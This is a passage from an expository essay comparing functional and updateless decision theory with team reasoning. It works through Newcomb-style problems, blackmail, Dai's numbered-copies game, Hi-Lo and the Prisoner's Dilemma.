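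Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the argument from dominance by appealing to the dependence between the twins. Defecting dominates if you hold the twin's choice fixed, but cooperating does better if you hold the dependence fixed. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance and that an appeal to dominance only restates causal decision theory. But the functional agent's comparison of $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection restates functional decision theory in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize this, and prefer to judge theories by how much their followers end up with.

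### Correlation without dependence

Evidential and functional decision theorists both cooperate in the twin dilemma. The usual example where they disagree is a medical case from the debate over Newcomb's problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The evidential theorist refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, whereas the functional theorist smokes because the cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure.

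Yudkowsky argues that the smoking case differs from Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a causal decision theorist who could bind herself would gladly promise to take one box, since the promise would make her richer. But she would have no interest in promising not to smoke, since that wouldn't make her any healthier.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that philosophers should drop the smoking example. If everybody were an evidential decision theorist, nobody would smoke, and the correlation meant to worry them would disappear. They prefer a case that Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein. Ann has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what Ann would do if she got a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are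 no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she wouldn't. Ann gets the letter, which explains all this.

The evidential theorist pays because, given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. The functional theorist refuses because refusing loses less on average. Let t be the chance of termites before any letter arrives. Someone who would pay loses $1,000,000 with probability t and $1,000 with probability 1 − t. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability t and otherwise loses nothing. Refusing saves $1,000 × (1 − t) on average, because paying affects only whether the letter comes, not whether there are termites.

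The same distinction matters for partners in a game. Suppose Ann learns that people with her surname and people with Bob's have tended to make matching choices, though not because of how they decide. An evidential theorist could treat this as a reason to cooperate, but a functional theorist would treat it as she does the pink calculators.

### One function at one input

The formula for functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't guarantee that its followers cooperate with each other, though people sometimes summarise the theory that way. The variable that Ann sets is the output of FDT for one set of beliefs P, one graph G and one observation x. If Bob also follows FDT but has different beliefs, or has seen something else, a different variable controls his act.

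Yudkowsky and Soares use this feature in their detailed treatment of the smoking example. The lesion affects what the agent wants, so she might be running either of two models, one in which she values smoking and one in which she slightly dislikes it. Each model has its own variable in her graph. When she imagines changing the output of the model in which she values smoking, she keeps her existing probabilities for the other model's output.

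If Ann and Bob both follow the theory, she can treat his act as changing with hers only if their inputs are the same or her graph contains some further arrow between them. The formula takes the graph G as given and includes no rule for drawing that arrow. In the twin dilemma, the arrow comes from the description of the twins.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less strict in everyday cases. They imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Ten causal decision theorists who know that the others are too will stay at home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a functional decision theorist among nine others like her will vote because she knows that they will reason symmetrically. That is plausible if all ten see the problem in exactly the same way. But real voters would have different beliefs,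 so the argument would have to assume that their reasoning is similar, as Hofstadter's did.

The agent's observations matter in a more surprising way. In another of their examples, a blackmailer writes a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000 and hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Ann receives a letter announcing that the program has started. Causal and evidential theorists would both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

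The functional theorist asks what would happen if her procedure's output on receiving such a letter were "pay" or "refuse", without updating her probabilities on the letter. Suppose the blackmailer has a chance e of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. With "pay" as the output, the letter always comes and Ann always loses $1,000. With "refuse", the letter comes with probability e and she loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is therefore better if e is below one in a thousand. She then refuses even with the letter in her hand, although this means the blackmailer predicted wrongly and the secret will come out.

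### From actions to policies

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, in an online post that Yudkowsky and Soares cite among their predecessors. Dai's agent also keeps its original probabilities for all the situations it might be in, even after it observes something. It treats the observation only as the input for which it must now supply an output. McAllister (2011) formalized two versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*.

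In the original version, which Dai now calls UDT1, the agent represents the world as a set of computer programs that may run the agent's own algorithm. An execution history E is a complete record of how those programs might run, and U(E) is its value to the agent. The agent also has a "mathematical intuition" M(X, Y, E), which is the probability that the history would be E if the algorithm returned output Y on input X. On receiving X, the agent calculates

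EU(Y) = the sum over all E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

for every possible Y, and returns the Y with the highest result.

Dai at first assumed that an agent that chose the best output for each input would automatically end up with the best overall plan, but then he found a game that made him doubt it. A being tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and if they choose the same, neither gets anything.

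The difficulty is what copy 1 should expect copy 2 to do. Suppose it thinks that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose A too. By symmetry, if it chooses B, copy 2 will choose B. They then get nothing either way, although they could do better by choosing differently. Suppose instead it thinks that if it chooses A, copy 2 will choose B, and by symmetry that if it chooses B, copy 2 will choose A. Both options then lead to $10, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and may as well choose A too, so they get nothing. Treating copy 2's choice as a fair coin toss doesn't help either, since A and B are then both worth $5.

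Dai's remedy, UDT1.1, is to choose a whole policy at once. A policy is a mapping f that assigns an output to every possible input. The agent puts its own input aside, works out the expected value of every mapping, which McAllister writes as the sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E), and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that mapping assigns to the input it received. In the numbered-copies game there are four mappings:

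| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if numbered 1, A if numbered 2 | B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are tied. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the policy that comes first alphabetically. With that rule, both follow "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2", and each gets $10.

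In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, nothing distinguished the twenty players from one another, so they had to roll dice to decide whether to send a telegram. This gave each of them a little under a 2 per cent chance of winning the billion. If the trillionaire had numbered the letters from 1 to 20, exact copies could have adopted the policy "send a telegram only if your number is 1", and each would have had a 5 per cent chance before reading her number. Players 2 to 20 would then have to stay out knowing that they would get nothing. An updateless player would do so because the policy was best before she knew her number.

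Choosing policies also takes much more calculation. With two possible outputs and ten possible inputs there are 1,024 mappings, and each further input doubles that number. Since an input includes everything the agent remembers, the number of inputs may be unlimited, in which case an agent can't evaluate every mapping in turn.

### Was the fix necessary?

McAllister questioned whether Dai had found a real fault in UDT1, since the formal theory leaves M open and some choices of M make UDT1 succeed. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then sees that only A pays, copy 2 sees that only B pays, and they get their money.

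Vladimir Nesov, who was working on the same problems, called this cheating. A designer who can choose M to fit each problem can make a UDT1 agent choose the right act in any problem, or the worst one. Nesov thought of mathematical intuition as a general way of reasoning, with limited computing power, about programs, so the designer would have to discover its output for a particular game and could not stipulate it.

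McAllister replied with three general conditions on M, none of which mentions the right answer. The agent must be certain what would follow from each output, its expectation about the output it chooses must be correct, and its expectation about any other output must match what would happen if someone interfered with that one run and left the other alone. He checked the possible cases and found that every M meeting all three conditions won the game.

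These conditions support UDT1 less than they seem to. They require each copy to predict the other's choice correctly, treat it as fixed, and choose the best reply, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. Dai's game has two equilibria in definite choices and both pay $10, so any copies that meet the conditions must succeed. In Hi-Lo, however, the conditions would allow two numbered copies to choose Lo, each correctly expecting the other to choose Lo. McAllister himself suspected that the condition about interference would fail in other games.

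Nesov also doubted that the two copies' positions are symmetric, because their inputs, "1" and "2", are different. A reasoner who can't prove what the other copy will do might still find something in the details of the program that slightly favours one answer, and that could be enough. He hoped for a solution in which each copy decides only its own act, since two agents with nothing in common can face the same coordination problem without a shared earlier self to choose a policy for them. Dai answered that he saw nothing in UDT1 that would treat the two inputs differently.

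On the game as Dai set it, his case is stronger. UDT1.1 reaches the answer through a step anyone can check, while UDT1 reaches it only if some unspecified part of the theory produces the right beliefs. How much this matters in other games depends on how an agent forms those beliefs. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which button to press, possibly different ones. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. If a UDT1 agent acts only on what it can prove from its own output, it is stuck when the copies have different instructions, because the payoff also depends on an input it didn't receive. But obeying is better whatever the other copy does, so even a best-response reasoner would obey. A UDT1 agent with ordinary probabilities would have to believe something strange about the other copy to disobey.

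Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, and then applies it to what she has observed. They describe this version in a footnote but use actions in their formula to keep the exposition simple, since as far as they could tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Ann and Bob face such a problem. With the simpler formula, a copy numbered 1 sets the output for the input "1" and needs an arrow, or a probability, for the output on "2", which is the difficulty Dai found in UDT1.

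### Supposing what logic rules out

If a function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. A functional agent who cooperates has therefore compared cooperating with a logically impossible alternative. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles and have no agreed account of how to reason with them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) relative to causal decision theory. Pearl showed how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows representing logical dependence that FDT needs.

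They considered avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which she could have done. But a predictor bases its prediction on the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, so she would again be supposing something impossible.

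In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to reasoning about what would happen if a decision function had an output that it does not have. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that understanding, supposing that Ann's function outputs "defect" when it does not would imply both that her twin defects and that her twin cooperates. Schwarz adds that an agent who keeps believing the basic facts of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them no longer has coherent probabilities. He also asks what happens to the function's outputs on other problems. If they change too, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of its advantages in a completely different one.

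Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage to reason about logical impossibilities. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This comparison helps with an agent who hasn't yet worked out her own output, because both outputs are open questions for her. It helps less with an agent who is already nearly sure that she will cooperate, and functional decision theory is supposed to work for her as well.

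They also argue that causal theorists have the same problem in another form. If the world is deterministic, a causal agent can take only one act, yet she imagines taking others. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds talk of controlling a function absurd. But it doesn't tell a functional agent how to fill in her graph, and Schwarz's question about the other outputs still needs an answer. This gap matters little in the twin dilemma, where she only has to fill in that two runs of one function agree. When her partner is merely similar to her, the whole decision may depend on how she fills in the graph.

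### Which function is it?

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it computes a different function. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function and only the notation differs. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. But under functional decision theory, whether an agent should cooperate with another may depend on whether they compute the same function.

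Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what functions are or how they exist, and say they describe two systems as implementing the same function only to simplify the exposition. This seems good enough for perfect twins, because any reasonable description of one twin's reasoning applies equally well to the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares can also represent an imperfect match. Their model of Newcomb's predictor has a variable that makes the prediction agree with the agent's procedure 99 per cent of the time, and one could model a partner in the same way, as a copy that sometimes makes mistakes.

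It is harder to say whether Bob is such a copy. His reasoning may be the same as Ann's if described broadly, as comparing the outcomes and choosing the best, but different if described in detail. Ann should expect his choice to change with hers only under the broad description, and nothing in the formula favours either description.

Schwarz gives the following example. I am deciding whether to have children, and I know that having them would make me miserable. I have reason to believe that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", I would probably not exist, and I would rather exist in misery than not at all. So if I follow FDT, I have children and am miserable, while a causal decision theorist in my place has none and lives a better life.

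A defender can answer that my father's beliefs and observations differed from mine, so the variable that controlled his choice is not the one I am setting. This follows from a strict reading of the formula, but that reading would also break the link between the ten voters, and between Ann and most of the people she will ever play with. If the defender reads the formula loosely enough to keep the voters linked, she will have trouble explaining why my choice is not also linked to my father's.

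### Who does better?

Schwarz thinks the advice to refuse blackmail is insane. He argues that if a secret would ruin you and you could keep it hidden for good by paying one dollar, you should pay. It is irrelevant that people who refuse tend not to be blackmailed, because you already are being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

He also doubts that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Among people in general, refusers may do better because they receive fewer letters. Yudkowsky and Soares think only the wider comparison counts, and they limit it to problems they call fair, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness, and so no precise statement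 of the claim that FDT does best.

Schwarz suggests another way to get the good results: changing what agents want. If each twin cared about the other's payoff as much as her own, a causal decision theorist would cooperate, and a proud or vengeful victim would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such changes would not help agents in Hi-Lo, though.

### Agents who want different things

Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a single account of rationality for both solo decisions and games. But V in their formula is what one agent values, and if Ann and Bob value different things, their models differ too. Dai described the move to UDT1.1 as straightforward when all the agents have the same code and preferences, but he was much less hopeful about other cases. Even though his two copies wanted the same outcome, it seemed to him that reasoning about how their outputs were connected had not been enough to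 reach it. He thought it might be necessary to first specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then work out how to get them to participate.

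## How a team reasoner chooses

Team reasoners start with the kind of merged objective that Dai thought agents with different preferences might need. Each asks which combination of choices would be best for the group, then does their own part of it. Ann, lost at the station, works out that she and Bob would do best to meet in the warm waiting room. She goes there because that is her part, without trying to predict where Bob will go.

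Philosophers had versions of this idea before Sugden's first paper on it in 1993. In 1967, David Hodgson used Hi-Lo to argue that a world of people following the best rules differs from one in which each does the most good they can. Donald Regan proposed a "cooperative utilitarianism" in 1980, and in 1989 Margaret Gilbert analysed how people form a "plural subject" by committing themselves to one another. Bacharach gave the idea its most mathematical form but died before finishing his book on it, *Beyond Individual Choice*, which Natalie Gold and Sugden edited for publication in 2006.

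### The steps of the reasoning

Bacharach's team reasoner computes the best profile open to the team, finds her own component, and performs it. Bacharach thought the last step followed logically from the first. In his example, two people meet on a path, and anyone who thinks that both should keep left has to accept that each should.

Some philosophers reject the rule behind this step, that anyone who wills something must also will whatever they know it entails. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, replies that ordinary decision theory needs a similar step. A person who makes a plan for the year has to carry it out one day at a time, and decision theorists have trouble explaining why it is rational for her to do today's share when she would rather do something else. So team reasoning is no worse off here than ordinary decision theory, though the comparison doesn't show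 that either has solved the problem.

Gold and Sugden write team reasoning as a schema, a list of premises with a conclusion, so that readers can compare it with individual reasoning. S is the group, A is a profile, and U is the team's objective, a function that scores each outcome by how much the group wants it. If the group has only one member, the schema becomes ordinary individual reasoning. The middle column below applies that case to a game, where an individual also needs a belief about what her partner will do.

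| | Ann as an individual | Ann as a member of a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I am the only member of the group {me}. | I am a member of S. |
| 2 | I see myself as an agent. | It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S. |
| 3 | I want my own payoff to be as large as possible. | It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as large as possible. |
| 4 | Given what I expect Bob to do, act *a* pays me more than any other. | It is common knowledge in S that A gives a higher U than any other profile. |
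| So | I should choose *a*. | I should choose my component of A. |

Line 2 requires the reasoner to identify with a group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. A 2020 article in the New Statesman compares the group's members to parts of a body carrying out one person's plan. Line 2 in the individual's column is so obvious that game theorists leave it out.

Line 3 replaces Ann's payoff with U. In Hi-Lo the players always get the same payoff, so U can be that payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma U might be the sum of the two payoffs, though any objective that ranks mutual cooperation first leads to the same conclusion.

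In Hi-Lo, the individual reasoner gets stuck at line 4, which requires an expectation about Bob that she has no way to form. A team reasoner compares whole profiles, so Bob's choice is part of what she evaluates. The four profiles in Hi-Lo give U the values 2, 0, 0 and 1, so she should choose Hi. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs sum to 6, 5, 5 and 2, so she should cooperate. Her conclusion is not conditional on Bob doing the same.

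The schema gives no conclusion when two profiles tie for best. Team reasoners would then need a shared tie-breaking rule, as Dai's numbered copies did.

Gold and Sugden think the arguments in both columns are valid, even though in the Prisoner's Dilemma Ann can use one to conclude "I should defect" and the other to conclude "we should not both defect". These conclusions seem contradictory, which they explain by saying that the premises are inconsistent with each other. In the individual's premises, Ann is an agent pursuing her own objective, and in the team's, Ann and Bob together are one agent. Ann has to take up one of these positions before she can reason about means to an end, and she can't occupy both at once.

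Unlike an arm, Ann can consider what would suit her, so Bacharach and Sugden both need to explain why she would ask the team's question. They disagree about the reason.

### Bacharach's frames

Bacharach's explanation is psychological. He used the word "frame" for the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation, and in his account she can't team reason unless her frame includes "we". He often compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit.

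Some features of a situation tend to bring "we" to mind. Bacharach put the most stress on strong interdependence, which a game has, roughly, if everybody would prefer some other possible outcome to one of its Nash equilibria. Hi-Lo has this feature because both players would rather meet in the warm room than in the cold one, and so does the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would rather cooperate than defect. Bacharach expected Hi-Lo to prompt the "we" frame in most people, but the Prisoner's Dilemma to do so less reliably, because a player may think that her partner could double-cross her. She sees a common interest if she attends to the two matched outcomes, and an opponent if she attends to the mismatched ones. On this account, people who find cooperating obvious and people who find defecting obvious are both right about the problem as they see it.

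According to Bacharach, people don't decide which frames they have. Gold distinguishes three steps by which a consideration affects what somebody does: she notices it, takes it to matter to her choice, and acts on it. A shopper in the 1980s might not have noticed that an orange came from South Africa, might have noticed and not cared, or might have cared and still bought it. For Bacharach, psychological processes take a person from noticing a group to thinking of it as "us", and then to reasoning as one of its members. He admitted in a footnote that he was simplifying when he assumed that everybody who identifies with a group team reasons.

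People can still influence each other's frames. Bacharach gives the example of someone asking "Would you like to dance?" Gilbert would treat the question as the first step towards a mutual commitment. Bacharach treats it as a prompt that may get the other person to see something the two of them could do together.

### Sugden's assurance

Sugden also thinks that people frame a problem as the team's or as their own, but he leaves them more to decide. A person who sees that a problem could be "ours" still has to decide whether to endorse team reasoning. She also needs assurance, which is reason to believe that the other members have endorsed it too. In the schema that Gold and Sugden give for his version, Ann should do her part if:

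1. she is a member of the group, identifies with it and acknowledges U as its objective;
2. she has reason to believe that Bob does the same, that he has reason to believe it of her, and so on;
3. she has reason to believe, in the same layered way, that Bob endorses and acts on this very schema;
4. they both have reason to believe, again with all the layers, that A is the unique best profile for U.

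A person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from what she already accepts, by rules of inference she accepts. This is a weaker condition than common knowledge, because what she has reason to believe may be false.

The third condition mentions the schema it belongs to, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden explain it by comparing the schema to an international treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early has bound itself, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others have ratified. Likewise, Ann can endorse this way of reasoning on her own, but it doesn't require her to do anything until she has reason to think Bob endorses it too.

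A person might get assurance that others will do their part from a public promise or from long experience. For example, if people in a town nearly always give directions to strangers who ask, each of them can take the practice as evidence that the others see it as a joint arrangement and will keep to it. Even with that assurance, each would still have to decide whether to endorse team reasoning.

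Sugden presents his schema as a consistent way of reasoning that many people endorse. He doesn't claim that it is valid in the way a proof is, and he doesn't think there is a neutral standard of rationality by which people who reject it are making a mistake.

### If Bob may not be a team reasoner

The first schema gives Ann assurance automatically. It applies only when everybody knows that everybody identifies with the group, so whenever it requires Ann to do her part, it also requires Bob to do his. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what Ann should do when she isn't sure that Bob sees the problem as one for the two of them.

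Bacharach's solution is circumspect team reasoning. He supposes that each player has some probability, ω, of identifying with the group, and that anyone who identifies knows ω. She looks for the plan that would be best for the group if everyone who identifies follows it and everyone else reasons as an individual, and then does her part. Gold and Sugden compare these players to members of an underground organisation who have each met only a few of the others. Everyone takes the same oath on joining, so each member knows what the others have sworn without knowing who they are.

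Ann may do badly as a result. If U is the sum of the payoffs, a mismatch in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 5 to the team and mutual defection only 2. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that Ann should then cooperate even if she is certain that Bob will defect, and accept a payoff of 0. If U instead ranked a mismatch below mutual defection, she would cooperate only if ω were high enough. Bacharach did not see this loss as a fault in the theory. He thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for their cause.

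Sugden objects both to the risk and to the objective that justifies it. He regards team reasoning as a way of cooperating for mutual advantage, so nobody should end up worse off for having done it. On his account, a team objective can't rank the outcome where only Ann cooperates above the one where both defect, and without assurance about Bob, Ann has no team reason to cooperate. She will then reason as an individual and defect. Gold and Sugden trace the disagreement to what it means to take on the group's objective. Bacharach's team reasoner wants the group to do well, even when other members let it down. Sugden's is ready to do her part, but she needn't want to pursue the objective if the others don't reciprocate.

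Sugden's rule protects Ann from being exploited, but it can also stop two willing people from cooperating. If Ann and Bob have both endorsed team reasoning and neither has any evidence about the other, they both defect. Bacharach's players would cooperate in the same position if ω were high enough, or for any ω if U were the sum of the payoffs.

In later papers Sugden relaxed the requirement that a team aim for the best profile. He now counts a convention as a team-reasoning solution if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee for themselves. In Hi-Lo, Ann can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by choosing Hi with probability 1/3. Meeting in the cold room gives her 1, so a convention of meeting there would qualify. Gold and Colman conclude that Sugden's most recent theory has lost the original attraction of team reasoning, which was that it picked out Hi as the only solution. In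 what follows, "Sugden's version" means the earlier one, in which the team aims for the best profile.

### Why altruism isn't enough

Team reasoning differs from caring about the other player's payoff. If Ann and Bob each care about the total payoff, the numbers in Hi-Lo double, but the game is otherwise the same. Gold and Colman show that giving weight to the other player's payoff in a weighted average doesn't change the numbers at all. Suppose each player gives weight λ to their own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. The two payoffs are equal in every cell of Hi-Lo, so if both are x, the weighted average is λx + (1 − λ)x = x for any λ.

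More elaborate motives don't help either. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suppose that people dislike being better or worse off than others, but the players are equally well off in every cell of Hi-Lo. The economist Matthew Rabin supposes that people like to return kindness. But if Ann and Bob both go to the cold room, each is treating the other as well as possible given where the other has gone, so neither has a reason to leave.

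Altruism does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where concern for the total makes cooperating dominant. But this depends on the numbers. Gold and Sugden give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10, mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 6 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each player wants the average of the two payoffs to be as high as possible, both have the following values:

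| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann cooperates | 8 | 5 |
| Ann defects | 5 | 6 |

Ann's best response to cooperation is now to cooperate, but her best response to defection is still to defect. Two altruists who expect each other to defect will both defect and get 6 each instead of 8. Their problem now has the same form as Hi-Lo. Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* raises this kind of failure as an objection to act utilitarianism, the view that each person should perform whichever act has the best expected results. Altruists who all follow this view often do worse than they would as a team. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should recognise both individual reasons and team reasons, without reducing one kind to the other.

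Bacharach proved that the best plan for a team is always an equilibrium among "benefactors", his name for people who each adopt the team's objective but still reason as individuals. However, benefactors can have other equilibria that are worse, and their reasoning doesn't rule these out. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) take Bacharach's results as support for Tuomela's view that thinking as a group member, which he calls the we-mode, is more than thinking as an individual who cares about the group's interests.

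Binmore would object that payoffs already include everything that matters to a player. If Ann really has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, she must defect, and if she cooperates, she must have had different payoffs. He called the argument that a rational player could cooperate "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden accept his conclusion for players who see the problem as "for me". In their view, the payoffs in the table show what Ann wants to achieve as an individual agent. If the agent is Ann and Bob together, the payoffs change to show what the pair wants to achieve.

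Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, disagrees with most of this literature and argues that team reasoning is a special kind of payoff transformation. The people in his model care about the group actions they take part in. If Ann cares about nothing else, choosing Hi is worth 2 to her and choosing Lo is worth 1, whatever Bob chooses, because she values each choice by the best joint action it could belong to. Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that nobody doubted that some set of payoffs would produce the right choice. If both players get 1 when they both choose Hi and 0 otherwise, Hi can never do worse than Lo. The same can be done for any theory that predicts a definite profile, by rewarding the players only for following the prediction. But then the players are no longer playing Hi-Lo, and whoever wrote the new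 payoffs had to know beforehand which choices they should produce.

Colman's argument is stronger if payoffs include everything the players want, as game theorists usually assume. If payoffs are only sums of money, Duijf's model is a possible account of how people feel about joint action. Even then, Ann would have to feel that she had taken part in a meeting in the cold room by going there, though Bob was in the warm one.

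What people do doesn't always show which way they reasoned. Ann and Bob might each go to the warm room because each expects the other to go there, as best-response reasoning recommends. Gold and Sugden (2006) make a similar point in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* with a trip to Edinburgh. Two people may plan their journeys separately and meet on the train, or one may check the timetable while the other buys the tickets. They go to Edinburgh together only in the second case, and Gold and Sugden attribute the difference to the reasoning that led to the travellers' intentions.

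### A reason to join

Even if Ann should cooperate when she sees the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem for the two of them, she needs a reason to see it that way, because as an individual she does better by defecting. If she has no reason to identify with the pair, team reasoning shows only what she should do once she has stopped asking what is best for her. This is the strongest objection to team reasoning as a theory of rational choice.

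The philosopher Susan Hurley thought a theory of rational choice should tell people "what the unit of agency among those possible should be". In her view, we should survey the units we could form, ask which would be best, and then do what we can to bring that one about. She pointed out that an individual can recognise that a group she belongs to could achieve outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone.

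That is true of Ann, who prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But it gives her a reason to want the team to exist, not a reason to do her part in it. Her first choice would be for Bob to join the team while she stayed out.

Gold and Colman ask why Ann's individual goals should be the standard, once we accept that groups can be agents too. The fact that individuals are the ones who choose doesn't seem to be enough to make their goals the standard. Strictly speaking, the one who chooses is a person at a moment, and most people don't think that what she wants at that moment should override the interests of her whole life.

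Hurley can also be read as saying that we should judge the possible units by goals that belong to no one in particular, such as the greatest overall good. Regan's theory works this way. He held that each of us should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences, given what those who aren't cooperating will do. This gives Ann a reason to join if she already has moral aims. People have asked why a rational person must have moral aims since at least Plato's *Republic*, and Gold and Colman don't think anybody has answered satisfactorily.

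Bacharach would say that Ann can never ask for such a reason, because she always evaluates her options from inside a frame and has no position outside both frames from which to compare them. Reasoning about means needs an agent who already has ends, so it can't be used to decide which agent to be. Standard game theorists also assume, without giving Ann a reason, that she sees herself as a separate individual. Sugden's defence is much the same, except that he thinks people do choose whether to team reason. He denies only that the choice can be right or wrong as a means to some end, since any end would have to belong to an individual or to a team.

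This reply is convincing for somebody who sees the problem in only one frame. It is less helpful to somebody who sees it in both, and Bacharach allowed in an earlier paper that both frames might come to mind at once. Ann may understand what would be best for her and what would be best for the pair, and still want to know which to act on.

Gold and Colman conclude that instrumental rationality, which takes a person's ends as given and concerns how to achieve them, can't give Ann a reason to identify with the pair. If she has one, they think it must come from morality. The philosopher David Gauthier claims that cooperating for mutual benefit is part of being rational, but he concedes that he lacks an argument connecting the two. Gold and Colman's conclusion would disappoint supporters of team reasoning who wanted it to show, without appealing to morality, that cooperation in the Prisoner's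 Dilemma is rational.

The objection is much weaker in Hi-Lo. Ann can't work out by individual reasoning whether to join the team there, because she can't work out what to expect of Bob. So, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, she has no definite answer to give up when she reasons as a team.

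## Why all three views choose Hi in Hi-Lo

Team reasoners choose Hi, and so do superrational players and functional decision theorists whose partners are copies of them. None of them has to start by estimating what Bob will do, the step where Ann got stuck at the station. Each has a different reason for skipping that estimate, and the reasons fail in different circumstances.

### Three calculations

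A superrational Ann assumes that Bob will reach the same answer as she does. The answer might be to randomise, so she supposes that both choose Hi with the same probability p. They then meet in the warm room with probability p² and in the cold room with probability (1 − p)², and each can expect

2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1.

If Ann and Bob each independently choose Hi with probability p, their expected payoff is 1 when p is 0 and 2 when p is 1. It is lowest at the game's mixed equilibrium, p = 1/3, where it is 2/3. The best strategy they could share is to choose Hi for certain.

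The comparison of 2 with 1 is essential because the existence of a single rational answer doesn't by itself lead to Hi. Gold and Colman set out an old argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. If a game has exactly one rational profile and the players know it, each can foresee what the other will do. If that profile were not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, and a rational player would depart. So the profile must be an equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, this rules out the mismatches but leaves both Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo.

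Binmore denied that Ann may treat the two matched outcomes as her options. In Hi-Lo, his objection still applies to her reasoning but not to her choice, because Hi is her best response once she expects Bob to choose Hi.

A functional decision theorist whose partner, Bob, runs the same function on the same input treats both choices as a single output. If that output is Hi, both players go to the warm room and she gets 2. If it is Lo, both go to the cold room and she gets 1. She therefore chooses Hi, even if she had previously put Bob's chance of choosing Hi at one in ten. A best-response reasoner with that opinion would choose Lo, which has an expected value of 0.9 to her, against 0.2 for Hi. But for the functional theorist, the one in ten was also an estimate of her own output, so she overrides it when she considers each output in turn.

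Functional decision theory chooses Hi even when the partner is an imperfect copy of the agent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated with the agent's as making the same choice with probability 0.8 and the opposite choice with probability 0.2. In Hi-Lo, the same assumption gives Hi an expected payoff of 1.6 and Lo an expected payoff of 0.8.

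The team reasoner ranks all four profiles without assuming that the choices will match, and she rejects the mismatches because they are worth 0 to the team. If the team may also randomise, with Ann choosing Hi with probability p and Bob with probability q, its expected payoff is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The possible values of p and q form a square, and the highest payoff on it is 2, when both are 1. The superrational player searches only the diagonal of the square, where p = q. She and the team reasoner agree about Hi-Lo because the best point happens to lie on that diagonal. In Dai's numbered-copies game, the best points are the two corners that are not on the diagonal.

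### Other ways to reach Hi

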